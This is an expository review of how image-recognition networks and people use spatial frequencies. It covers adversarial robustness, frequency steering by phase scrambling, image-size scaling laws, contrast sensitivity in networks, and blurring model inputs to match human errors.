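U(i, j) is a grating with i cycles across the picture and j down it, scaled so that every grating has the same energy. The number v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random for each colour channel. Measuring the error rate with each grating added in turn gives a map called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has about 500 distinct gratings. Testing a network on all of them is easy, but testing a person would take a very long time.

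A standard network trained on small photographs had low error only at the centre of the map, where the gratings have the lowest frequencies, and it failed with most other gratings. Training with random pixel noise or adversarial perturbations made networks much more resistant to high frequencies but less resistant to low ones. On more realistic damage, these networks likewise did better with noisy and many blurred pictures but worse with fog or reduced contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies.

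The 1/f law helps to explain this. Random pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are weakest at high ones, so the noise swamps the fine detail first. A network trained on such pictures learns to depend on the coarse structure that survives, so it is more vulnerable when that structure is disturbed. It also gives up useful evidence, since Yin and colleagues showed in the high-pass experiment described earlier that fine detail alone is enough to classify many photographs. Training against low-frequency disturbance did not simply have the opposite effect. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that had the same frequencies as fog, it became worse at recognising foggy pictures, so resistance to random noise in a band evidently does not guarantee resistance to other changes in that band.

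Both the heat maps and the masking study show that adversarial training makes networks more vulnerable to low-frequency noise, but only the heat maps show a clear gain in resistance to high-frequency noise. The low contrast in the masking study may partly explain this difference. Yin and colleagues found that reduced contrast especially harms adversarially trained networks, so these networks may have begun the masking test closer to 50 per cent. Less noise in any band would then push them below that level, making their channels look wider.

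### Larger and newer networks

The heat maps describe networks from 2019, and most of the networks in the 2023 comparison are also several years old. In that comparison, larger networks of the same design tended to have narrower channels. The widths below follow from the fits in the supplement to *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

| Design | Small | Medium | Large |
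|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (small, base, large) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| ResNet (18, 50 and 152 layers) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The differences are about as large as the fitting errors, and larger networks also tolerate more noise, which makes a channel look narrower by this measure. The trend is still what one would expect if scale made networks more like people. The 18 networks that Peiris and colleagues tested in 2026 had critical bands about two octaves wide on average, narrower than almost any in the 2023 study, although differences in method could explain this.

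In the 2026 preprint, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that recent foundation models, which train on very large datasets, may behave differently from older networks, but they did not test any. They expect these models to resist noise by suppressing it, whereas the human brain still represents the noise alongside the object. A masking test could at least show whether the models' channels are narrower. It would need smaller steps in noise level than the 2023 study used, and a threshold set relative to each model's accuracy on clean pictures, so that a model that tolerates more noise wouldn't appear to use fewer frequencies.

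## Whether a frequency preference explains robustness

A network is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when an attacker makes small changes to a picture, chosen to mislead it as much as possible. Such changes rarely fool people. Networks that resist them well also tend to be more sensitive to low frequencies, which suggests that this preference might produce the robustness. If it did, engineers could make a network more robust by training it to use the right band. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, but the networks they steered towards the band where noise most disrupts human recognition became less robust.

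### Reading frequencies from an attack

These studies measure frequency preference with a third probe, besides filtering and added noise. An attack program takes a picture x that the network labels correctly as y and looks for the small change τ that raises the network's loss L the most:

τ = argmax L(f(x + τ), y), with the size of τ at most ε

The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from random noise. It calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats. With ε = 4/255, no pixel changes by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The researcher then takes the Fourier transform of the perturbation τ and calculates what share of its energy falls in each frequency band.

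The probe assumes that an attack limited in size will change the image most at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* explains why mathematically. The Fourier transform redescribes a picture as gratings, so transforming the pixel gradient gives the gradient for each grating. Attacks follow the gradient, and their energy was spread across frequencies in much the same way as the gradient's. Researchers cannot run this probe on people because they cannot calculate a person's gradient, so the human data still come from masking.

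Sensitivity is the effect of a small change in a band, which is not the same as reliance on what the band normally contains. Suppose a classifier calculates

score = 1 × L + 3 × H

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. In photographs, L is +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, while H is +1 or −1, because high frequencies are weak. The low band supplies 10 of the 13 points in a typical cat's score. But the most damaging change of a given total energy has three times the amplitude in the high band, which puts 90 per cent of its energy there. Papers often call this measure "frequency reliance" all the same, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) does.

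The probe is approximate even as a measure of sensitivity. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested it on linear networks, whose gradient is their weights. The rank correlation between the spectrum of the weights and that of the perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.35. They suggest that an attack may use just a few of the directions to which a network is sensitive, because it only has to change the answer. The limit on how much each pixel can change may also weaken the correlation, because it leads the attack to change most pixels by the full amount, whatever the size of their gradients.

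Their main finding was that a network's architecture affects the spectrum of the perturbations. A convolutional network's filters cover only a few pixels, and a pattern that small spreads over a wide range of frequencies, which pushed the perturbations towards high frequencies. Vision transformers had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18, yet the attack still succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of pictures. A low-frequency spectrum therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, although the success rates were too close to 100 per cent to rank the networks by how robust they are.

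The spectrum of an unrestricted attack shows where the attack puts its energy, but the network may be just as easy to fool at other frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks on vision-language models were highly effective whether they used low frequencies, high frequencies or both.

### The case for low frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* used the probe in 2019. Perturbations for an ordinary network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies, while those for an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. The paper warned that removing high frequencies from images would not make a network safe, since an attacker could look for weaknesses in the remaining frequencies.

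Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) made a more ambitious claim in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They used two networks that earlier work had trained to classify pictures and to match V1 recordings from a mouse or a monkey. For each network, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed its answer, and the frequency below which half the perturbation's energy lay. They also ran a swap test, which combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. They moved the dividing line between the two frequency ranges until the network favoured both labels equally. A lower dividing line means a stronger preference for low frequencies.

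| Network | Smallest effective change (brightness steps) | Half-energy frequency (cycles per pixel) | Dividing line (share of highest frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-18 matched to mouse V1 | 3.09 | 0.316 | 0.371 |
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 1.93 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| VGG-19 matched to monkey V1 | 2.64 | 0.306 | 0.376 |

White noise would have a half-energy frequency of about 0.40. The mouse data fit the hypothesis well, but the monkey data fit it less well because the network became 37 per cent harder to fool while its half-energy frequency barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also represents robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate that monkey V1 neurons prefer about 16 cycles per image, compared with 3 for mouse V1, at the sizes the animals saw the pictures.

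They then compared 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10. All the robust ones had lower half-energy frequencies than the ordinary ones. An ordinary network also became more robust when they trained it with a fixed blurring layer in front. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but the layer both makes the network use low frequencies and weakens any fine-grained perturbation before it reaches the trained part of the network.

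The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks preferred low frequencies but performed worse on ordinary corrupted images than the standard network did. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features in larger images may not be entirely low-frequency. Their swap test is good evidence that many robust networks favour low frequencies, but it doesn't show that this preference makes them robust.

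Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for links between frequency bias and generalization in 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, so architecture can't explain any differences between them. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass pictures divided by accuracy on intact ones, averaged over four cutoffs. Across all 48 networks, this bias correlated with adversarial robustness but not with accuracy on new photographs, damaged pictures, or drawings and other renditions.

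The results differed by training method. Among adversarially trained networks, some low-frequency bias was associated with greater adversarial robustness, but too much was associated with less. Among the others, low-frequency bias correlated moderately with performance on every benchmark except accuracy on ordinary photographs. High-frequency bias was associated with better performance on every benchmark except adversarial attacks, although even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias averaged only 9 per cent accuracy on high-pass pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well a network generalises. They also found that the centre frequency of the band in which noise disrupts recognition correlated with none of their benchmarks.

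### Networks trained to match human brain activity

Shao and colleagues started from seven networks that their group had already trained to match people's brain responses to photographs, each in a different region of the ventral stream. Networks matched to later regions were more robust. Control networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show these gains.

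Two frequency preferences were candidate explanations for robustness. Li and colleagues had proposed a preference for low frequencies. The other candidate was a preference for the octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* had identified as the human channel by adding noise. Shao and colleagues cite that study as evidence that concentrating on this octave goes with robustness, but its adversarially trained networks, which were more robust, had wider channels that were further from the human one. Shao and colleagues had a better reason to test the octave, because blurring meant to favour low frequencies usually lets some of it through. On a 224-pixel picture, a 1.5-pixel Gaussian blur keeps half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 6 per cent at 56.

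For each network, they measured how much the share of perturbation energy in each band differed from an ordinary network's. They then correlated this difference with the gain in robustness across the seven matched networks and three controls.

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

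A correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the ten networks by energy in the human channel gave almost the same order as ranking them by robustness, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. The spectra hardly changed with other attack methods and limits. But rank correlations don't measure the size of differences, and the shifts in energy were small. The bands are also not independent, because their shares add up to 100 per cent, so a network with less energy in the top octave must have more in the others. The correlation for 7 to 14 cycles per image is the weakest of the four, and with six bands tested it could be due to chance.

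### Steering networks with phase scrambling

To find out whether the frequency preference produced the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour particular bands. They used phase scrambling, which leaves every grating in the picture at its original strength but moves the stripes of some gratings to random positions. For a grating with phase φ and a random phase φᵣ, the new phase is

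φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)]

where M is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the grating's frequency. The formula treats each phase as an arrow pointing in some direction, mixes the two arrows in the proportions M and 1 − M, and takes the direction of the result. The original phase survives if M is 1 and disappears if M is 0. At M = 0.75, the new phase is always within 20 degrees of the original. For the human channel, M followed a bell curve centred on 39.6 cycles per image and above one half from 28 to 56. Edges and shapes in that octave therefore stayed recognisable, while everything else turned into a cloudy texture of normal strength.

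They scrambled about 30 per cent of the training pictures for weak steering and 50 per cent for strong steering, except in the strong condition that used a mixture of blur masks, where they scrambled 80 per cent. They left the test pictures unaltered. For each condition, they trained five ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories.

Shao and colleagues also tried filtering, which steered the networks much less precisely. Removing everything outside the human channel shifted only a little perturbation energy into it, and removing everything above 3.5 cycles per image mostly raised the energy in bands outside the target. They suggest that filtering makes the other bands unavailable in some images without discouraging the network from using them.

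The earlier classifier, which adds the evidence L and H from the low and high bands, shows why it matters whether a band is removed or scrambled. If half the training pictures lack the high band, H is zero in those pictures. A large weight on H does no harm there and helps with the intact half, so training does little to reduce it. If the high band is scrambled instead, H takes random values of normal size in those pictures. Any weight on H then causes errors in that half, and training will reduce it.

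Filtering the training pictures has another weakness at higher frequencies, where photographs have little energy. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, a network trained only on the middle band of CIFAR-10 pictures labelled 34 per cent of intact pictures correctly, and one trained only on the high band labelled 15 per cent correctly. Networks trained on a loss with a penalty that steered them towards the same bands reached 91 and 94 per cent. Shao and colleagues left some training pictures intact in every condition, so this problem should have affected their networks less.

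### What steering did to robustness

The researchers used perturbation spectra to confirm that phase scrambling had shifted each network towards the intended band. They then measured accuracy at seven attack strengths and quantified robustness as the area under the accuracy curve.

| Part of the picture left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles per image | Lower, and lower still with stronger steering |
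| Below 3.5 cycles per image | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a 1.5-pixel blur would keep | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies that a mixture of blurs would keep | Similar or slightly higher |
| Below 3.5 in some pictures, 28 to 56 in others | Lower |
| Everything except 28 to 56 | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 | Lower, by a larger amount |

Steering networks towards the human channel did harm, even in combination with low frequencies, which gave a spectrum closer to that of the brain-matched networks. It should have helped most if the channel were responsible for the robustness. Part of the harm may come from lower accuracy before any attack, which also reduces the area under the curve. Training on mostly scrambled pictures could lower that accuracy.

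The supplement compares networks steered towards low frequencies with brain-matched networks trained using nearly the same recipe. One network, steered towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image, shifted its preference towards low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-matched networks did, but was no more robust than any of them. Another, steered with the mixture of blur masks, shifted up to four times as far and was about as robust as the network matched to LO, a region fairly late in the ventral stream. The LO-matched network had shifted only minimally. Low-frequency steering can evidently improve robustness, but it takes a much larger shift to get the same gain, so something else must account for most of the brain-matched networks' robustness. The group's earlier conference poster, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), reported no gain in any condition,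 a stronger claim than the paper's results support.

The 1.5-pixel condition does not test Li's proposal as well as it appears to. Li and colleagues chose that blur for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide. At that size, it keeps 61 per cent of the amplitude at 3.4 cycles per image. On the 224-pixel pictures that Shao and colleagues used, it keeps 61 per cent at 24 cycles per image, nearly three octaves higher.

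### Shared causes and the geometry of categories

A frequency profile can accompany robustness without causing it. Matching a network to the brain might change both separately, or robustness might change the profile. Adversarial training is an example of the second possibility, because it is designed only to increase robustness but also moves perturbations towards low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* similarly reports that units in robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those preferred in monkey V1.

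Shao and colleagues think that steering affects which frequencies a network uses but not what information it extracts from them. To test this, they measured how much a network's responses differed between every pair of 1,000 photographs, did the same for one person's brain responses, and correlated the two sets of differences. Most steered networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks. Strong steering with the mixture of blurs modestly increased similarity to V1 and to V4, an intermediate region. The brain-matched networks scored much higher in these regions, as expected, since they were trained to match them.

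Their alternative explanation concerns the geometry of a network's representations. Each picture produces a pattern of activity, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. All the views of one object, from different angles and in different light, form a surface in that space. The ventral stream may reshape these surfaces until a flat boundary can separate one object from another. This would make features more important if they differ between objects but stay stable across views, as coarse shape often does and fine texture often doesn't. A preference for certain frequencies would then emerge even if nothing had selected for frequency itself.

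The group's earlier work supports this explanation. Brain-matched networks had more compact and more easily separated categories, and giving networks only the coarse geometry of human brain responses qualitatively reproduced the robustness gains. The explanation is still incomplete, because a network can have wide gaps between categories and still amplify tiny pixel changes enough to cross them. The geometry would have to account both for the wide gaps and for small pixel changes causing only small movements in this space.

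Shao and colleagues' results do not rule out frequency altogether. They steered networks only through the training pictures, which shifts the whole network at once, whereas neurons within a single brain region prefer many different frequencies. They acknowledge that the brain's tuning may depend on its wiring in ways that training pictures cannot reproduce. They also used only one fairly small convolutional design. They checked that steering had worked using the perturbation spectrum, which measures sensitivity, so a swap test like Li's would be a useful second check. The target may also have been wrong, because the 2026 reanalysis of the human masking data puts the centre of the human channel between 14 and 19 cycles per image, an octave or more below the centre they used.

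Steering an ordinary network toward a frequency preference tests whether that preference is enough to produce robustness, but not whether brain-matched networks need it to be robust. Researchers could test this by matching a network to the brain while adding a penalty to the loss that keeps its frequency sensitivity the same as an ordinary network's. If the network were as robust as one matched without the penalty, the frequency shift would be a by-product of the matching. If much of the gain in robustness disappeared, the shift would be necessary for that gain, even though it is not enough by itself.

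## Matching image scale and filters to human vision

Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles per image tests for human-like vision only if people use that band, and that depends on the visual angle the image fills. A network's input has no visual angle, so researchers who compare networks with people have to assume one, and they have not all chosen the same one.

### Picture size and the human band

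As image size changes, the band of frequencies people use would stay fixed in cycles per image if they always relied on the same features of an object, or in cycles per degree if they always relied on the frequencies their eyes handle best.

Research on letters found something in between. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) reports critical-band masking with letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees in size, in several fonts and alphabets. The researchers expected the first rule to hold, but the channel's frequency in cycles per degree grew only as the two-thirds power of line frequency. Line frequency is the number of strokes crossed by a straight line through the letter, divided by the letter's size. Shrinking a letter to an eighth of its size raises its line frequency eightfold but the channel's frequency only fourfold, so people use half as many cycles per letter to read the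 smaller letter.

Yancy and colleagues found the same law for photographs. Seven people sorted 1,050 ImageNet pictures into 16 categories, with noise in one of seven bands. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds and was 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide. The channel was about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the two-thirds law. For a picture w degrees wide,

centre in cycles per degree ∝ w^(−2/3)

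and multiplying by w gives

centre in cycles per image ∝ w^(1/3)

Widening the image from 3 to 12 degrees therefore lowers the band 2.5-fold in cycles per degree and raises it 1.6-fold in cycles per image. The table compares this law with the two simple rules, assuming the band is centred on 20 cycles per image when the image is 6 degrees wide.

| Picture width | Two-thirds law (cycles per degree) | Two-thirds law (cycles per image) | Same features always (cycles per image) | Same cycles per degree always (cycles per image) |
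|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 5.3 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| 6° | 3.3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 12° | 2.1 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

Humans therefore do not use the same band, in cycles per image, at every size. A 1.6-fold shift is two thirds of an octave, so a target band chosen for one of these sizes would still overlap the human channel at the others. Over the full range of letter sizes in the 1997 study, the same law implies a fivefold shift, or more than two octaves.

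The abstract's frequency units look like a misprint. It gives the noise bands as 0.2 to 14 cycles per image, which would exclude most of the range where earlier masking experiments had found the human channel. The bands in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and dividing those figures by eight gives 0.22 and 14. The printed figures are probably in cycles per degree, although none of the three pictures was eight degrees wide. The abstract also omits the centre frequencies, so it shows how the band moves with size but not where it lies at any particular size.

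A compromise between the two rules makes sense if people choose the most useful frequencies they can see well. As a letter grows, its coarsest structure falls below 1 cycle per degree, where sensitivity is poor, so finer parts of the letter become more useful. Peripheral vision may also contribute, because the edges of a 12-degree picture are six degrees from its centre. A person looking at the middle sees fine detail at those edges less well than at the edges of a small picture.

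The two-thirds law may not hold for other methods. Hall and colleagues tested letters from about 0.7 to 5.3 degrees high. When they masked whole letters with filtered noise, the centre frequency in cycles per letter rose steadily with size, as the law predicts. When they filtered the letters instead, the centre frequency stayed nearly constant for small letters and rose faster for large ones.

### The size assigned to a network's picture

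An image shown to a network has a size in degrees of visual angle only if the researcher assigns one. The table lists four such sizes and where each puts a grating of 4 cycles per degree, which is near the peak of human sensitivity.

| Comparison | Assumed width | 4 cycles per degree, in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| The model-vs-human benchmark | 3° | 12 |
| Tests of foundation models | 3.7° | 15 |
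| Tests of multimodal language models | 4° | 16 |
| Brain-Score | 8° | 32 |

The benchmark sets the image width to the size at which its human participants saw the pictures. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics …?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) assume 60 pixels per degree because that is typical of modern monitors. They call the choice arbitrary and note that a different value would shift a model's results along the frequency axis. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use 64 pixels per degree for the same reason. Under their convention, a network whose sensitivity peaks at 16 cycles per image would peak at almost the same frequency as human vision, but if the picture filled eight degrees, it would peak at 2 cycles per degree.

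Changing the assumed size can also change the picture itself. Brain-Score, a platform that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour, treats every input as eight degrees wide. To show the benchmark's three-degree pictures at the right scale, it shrinks them to 84 pixels wide and fills the rest of the 224-pixel input with grey. This removes fine detail, and Wolff and colleagues note that error consistency scores from Brain-Score don't match the original benchmark's.

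### Contrast sensitivity in networks

Researchers can avoid relying entirely on an assumed size by measuring a network's own contrast sensitivity function and comparing its shape with the human one. A person can say whether a grating is visible, but most networks have no such response, so researchers have to choose how to derive one from the network's activity.

*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) revisits the idea, from about three decades earlier, that human contrast sensitivity results from cleaning up the signal from the retina. Autoencoders are networks trained to reproduce their input, and these were trained to restore pictures degraded by blur and noise. The best one matched the human contrast sensitivity curve with an error of 11 per cent of the maximum sensitivity. Deeper networks restored pictures better but had less human-like curves, so the human curve must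 depend on the number of layers available to clean up the signal as well as on the need to clean it up.

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, tested 240 networks already trained for various tasks. They left the networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier on each one's internal activity to judge which of two photographs had more contrast. They then showed the classifier pairs of images, one with a grating and one without, and found the lowest contrast at which it could identify the image with the grating. Every type of network, including those trained to recognise objects, had a human-like sensitivity curve for brightness at some layer, rising to a peak at middle frequencies and then falling. Networks trained to restore or reproduce pictures came closest to people. Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that deep networks model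 human contrast sensitivity faithfully.

Both 2025 studies criticize the use of a trained classifier, because the result may depend on what the classifier learned as well as on the network. The choice of classifier can matter a lot. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, a ResNet-18 trained to detect gratings in noise was on average only 3 per cent less sensitive than an ideal observer, while a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, was 63 per cent less sensitive on the same task. Akbarinia and colleagues limited this problem by using a linear classifier and never training it on gratings. But the photographs it trained on have strong low frequencies and weak high ones, which could have affected the shape of the curve. Looking for a human-like curve at any depth also makes finding one in each network more likely.

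Cai and colleagues trained nothing. They gave each of 45 models a faint pattern and a plain grey field, and measured the difference between the two sets of activity, F₁ and F₂, as an angle:

difference = (1/π) · arccos[F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|)]

The difference between a model's responses to two images is 0 if the activity has the same direction for both and 1 if the directions are opposite. The researchers had to modify the models to accept finer brightness values than ordinary image files contain, because one step in such a file is often larger than the human threshold. If a model detected contrast as people do, all patterns at the human threshold would produce the same small difference, whatever their frequency. None of the models did this. DINOv2 was most sensitive to middle frequencies, roughly as people are, but OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded very inconsistently across frequencies.

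The same models matched people better on patterns well above the detection threshold. A faint pattern is harder to see on top of a stronger one of similar frequency, and the best versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP closely reproduced this effect. They also came fairly close to human contrast constancy. People need much more contrast to detect a very fine grating than a medium one, but once both are clearly visible, gratings of equal physical contrast look about equally strong. A contrast sensitivity function therefore doesn't describe how strongly people see the visible parts of a photograph.

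Measuring the angle between sets of activity can also bias the comparison with humans. Cai and colleagues tried several measures of difference and kept the one that agreed best with human data. Because this choice favours a match, the models' failure to match human thresholds is more convincing, and their successes are less so. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues object that the network does not necessarily use such a distance as a signal of visible contrast. They tested CLIP by checking whether its response to an image was closer to its response to the text "an image with a pattern" or "a flat image". On this test, CLIP's curve was higher and much flatter than those of the multimodal language models.

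These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Akbarinia and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can extract a human-like curve from many networks. This means the information is available inside those networks, but not necessarily that the rest of each network uses it in the same way. For the CLIP family, the two methods that added no trained classifier gave results with little resemblance to human thresholds, one because the responses were irregular and the other because the curve was flat.

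### Blurring only the model's pictures

If a network doesn't lose fine detail as the eye does, researchers can remove that detail from the picture first. Wolff and colleagues did this with the model-vs-human benchmark, whose pictures people had already classified. They blurred only the copies they gave to the models. They meant the blur to bring the models' input closer to what had reached the participants' visual cortex, whereas researchers in the earlier experiments removed information to find out whether an observer needed it.

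The idea came from an unexpected result with Imagen, an image generator that had the highest error consistency with people of any model so far. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures makes a model see more like a person. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. A picture that small cannot hold more than 32 cycles along each side, so shrinking acts as a low-pass filter.

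They compared models with people on three measures. One is accuracy over the benchmark's 17 experiments. Another is error consistency, the κ introduced earlier, which is 0 if two observers' errors coincide as often as chance predicts and 1 if they coincide perfectly. The benchmark calculates κ between the model and each person at each distortion strength, then averages the results.

The third measure is shape bias. The benchmark calculates it from 1,200 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counts only answers that name one of the two objects:

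shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match a picture's shape or texture, so a model that named the shape in 12 pictures and gave irrelevant answers to the other 1,188 would have a perfect shape bias of 1. This makes the measure hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
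|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to human answers | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blurring the pictures with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels gave OpenCLIP the same average accuracy and shape bias as people, and halved the gap in error consistency between Imagen and people. Shrinking the pictures as Imagen does was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's. A model therefore doesn't need to be trained to generate pictures to reach these scores. Such training could still have contributed to Imagen's scores, since Imagen has a higher shape bias than OpenCLIP with shrunken pictures.

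The last row comes from a filter that could strengthen or weaken each frequency separately. Wolff and colleagues adjusted its 12,544 values to make the model right where people were mostly right and wrong where they were mostly wrong. They used fewer than 12,000 pictures and held none out for testing, so 0.38 is probably a little too high. Even so, the resulting filter was low-pass and beat the plain blur by only 0.01. This is good evidence that low-pass filters are close to the best choice for this model and benchmark.

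Blurring pictures at test time also raised error consistency more than training on blurred pictures did. Models trained with Jang and Tong's blur method stayed below 0.2 on this measure. Wolff and colleagues suggest that training on blur makes a network less vulnerable to it, which changes its errors. Networks trained on sharp pictures handle blurred ones badly, which was a drawback in the ablation experiments but may therefore be useful here.

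### The case for a match with the eye

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it copies the filtering in the human eye and early visual system. They took a published formula for contrast sensitivity S at each spatial frequency f and flicker rate t, and adapted it to a picture that appears for T seconds. Switching a picture on and off introduces a whole range of flicker rates, so they combined the sensitivities at all of them:

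S_T(f) = √{∫ S(f, t)² · T² · sinc²(πtT) dt}

The sinc term, sinc(x) = sin(x)/x, gives the strength of each flicker rate in a display lasting T seconds. With T at 0.2 seconds, people's loss of sensitivity at low frequencies matters less, and the resulting curve is close to a low-pass filter. With this curve as the filter, OpenCLIP had an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from its result with the best blur. This is the paper's best evidence because the human curve came from other experiments, whereas the blur width was chosen by its benchmark score.

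Wolff and colleagues also report that the Gaussian filter closest to this curve is about as wide as the best blur. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because they weighted the errors in the fit by 1/f². Over their range of 0.33 to 42.6 cycles per degree, about two thirds of the weight falls below 1 cycle per degree, which is 3 cycles per image for their pictures. Less than 3 per cent falls above 28 cycles per image. The weighting follows the strength of a single grating in a typical photograph but doesn't account for the larger number of gratings at high frequencies. Including that number would give every octave equal weight and put almost a third of the total above 28 cycles per image. However, they say that the best width hardly changes with the exact exponent.

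Contrast constancy is a more basic problem for this explanation. The human curve describes the faintest patterns people can see, so a filter with the same shape weakens strong edges and textures that people would see at nearly full strength. The filter may still be a reasonable approximation, since most fine detail in photographs is faint and many of the benchmark's distortions make it fainter.

The explanation also depends on the network's contrast sensitivity before filtering. The flat curve that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured in CLIP fits the experiment better than a human-like one, because the filter would then add a loss of detail that the network lacks. Wolff and colleagues instead cite the autoencoder study and Akbarinia's as evidence that networks already have a human-like curve for long viewing times, and suggest that the blur adapts it to 200 milliseconds. But filtering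 such a network's input with another human curve would apply much of the loss twice.

### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Blurring reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues point out that this could raise error consistency by itself, because a model that is more accurate than people can't share all their errors. If two observers have accuracies a and b and are both right on a proportion r of the pictures, κ can be written as

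κ = 2(r − ab) / (a + b − 2ab)

The largest possible r is the lower of the two accuracies. If we treat the benchmark as one large experiment, a model with an accuracy of 0.78 and a person with an accuracy of 0.72 can reach a κ of at most 0.84, but two observers with accuracies of 0.72 can reach 1. If OpenCLIP had kept the same fraction of its maximum when its accuracy fell, its score would have risen from 0.28 to 0.33, and that rise is more than half of the actual gain.

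However, lower accuracy doesn't automatically have this effect. Randomly turning some of OpenCLIP's correct answers into errors until its accuracy was 0.72 would give a κ of 0.24 by the same formula, lower than before. Blurring must therefore have caused errors mainly on pictures that people also found difficult. A filter doesn't have to be human-like to do this, since many kinds of damage probably affect difficult pictures most, and pictures that are difficult for people are often difficult for models too.

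The most helpful comparison would be between blur and another handicap that lowers accuracy equally, such as reduced contrast or added noise. Wolff and colleagues tried high-pass filters, which gave low error consistency, but these also reduced accuracy drastically, so the comparison wasn't matched. OpenCLIP models tended to have their highest error consistency when they were as accurate as people, as expected under the rival explanation. But blurring helped almost every model, including an ordinary ResNet-101, which was probably less accurate than people to start with, so blur would move its accuracy further from theirs.

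Changing the size at which people see the pictures could separate the explanations. If the blur copies the eye, its best width should stay the same in degrees of visual angle. Showing the pictures at 12 degrees instead of 3 should then shrink the best width from 2.5 pixels to about 0.6. If the blur works by lowering the model's accuracy to the human level, and people are about as accurate at both sizes, the best width should stay near 2.5 pixels.

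The best scores on the benchmark are also well below the maximum possible. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average error consistency is 0.674, for a model with an accuracy of 0.67. This is well above the 0.43 between people, because the ideal set of answers would match what most people got right and wrong, without any one person's slips. At higher accuracies the maximum falls, reaching zero for a model that never makes a mistake.

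### The best blur and the masking band

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels removes most of the band that the 2023 masking study identified as the human channel. On a 224-pixel image, the filter's standard deviation in frequency is 224 ÷ (2π × 2.5), or 14.3 cycles per image, so it keeps exp[−f² / (2 × 14.3²)] of the amplitude at f cycles per image.

| Frequency (cycles per image) | Amplitude kept |
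|---|---|
| 7 | 89% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 28 | 15% |
| 40 | 2% |
| 56 | 0.04% |

Noise disrupted people's object recognition most between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a fitted peak near 40. But OpenCLIP's errors became more like people's when its images contained almost nothing at 40 cycles per image or above. If both results describe the frequencies people use to recognise objects, they place those frequencies more than an octave apart.

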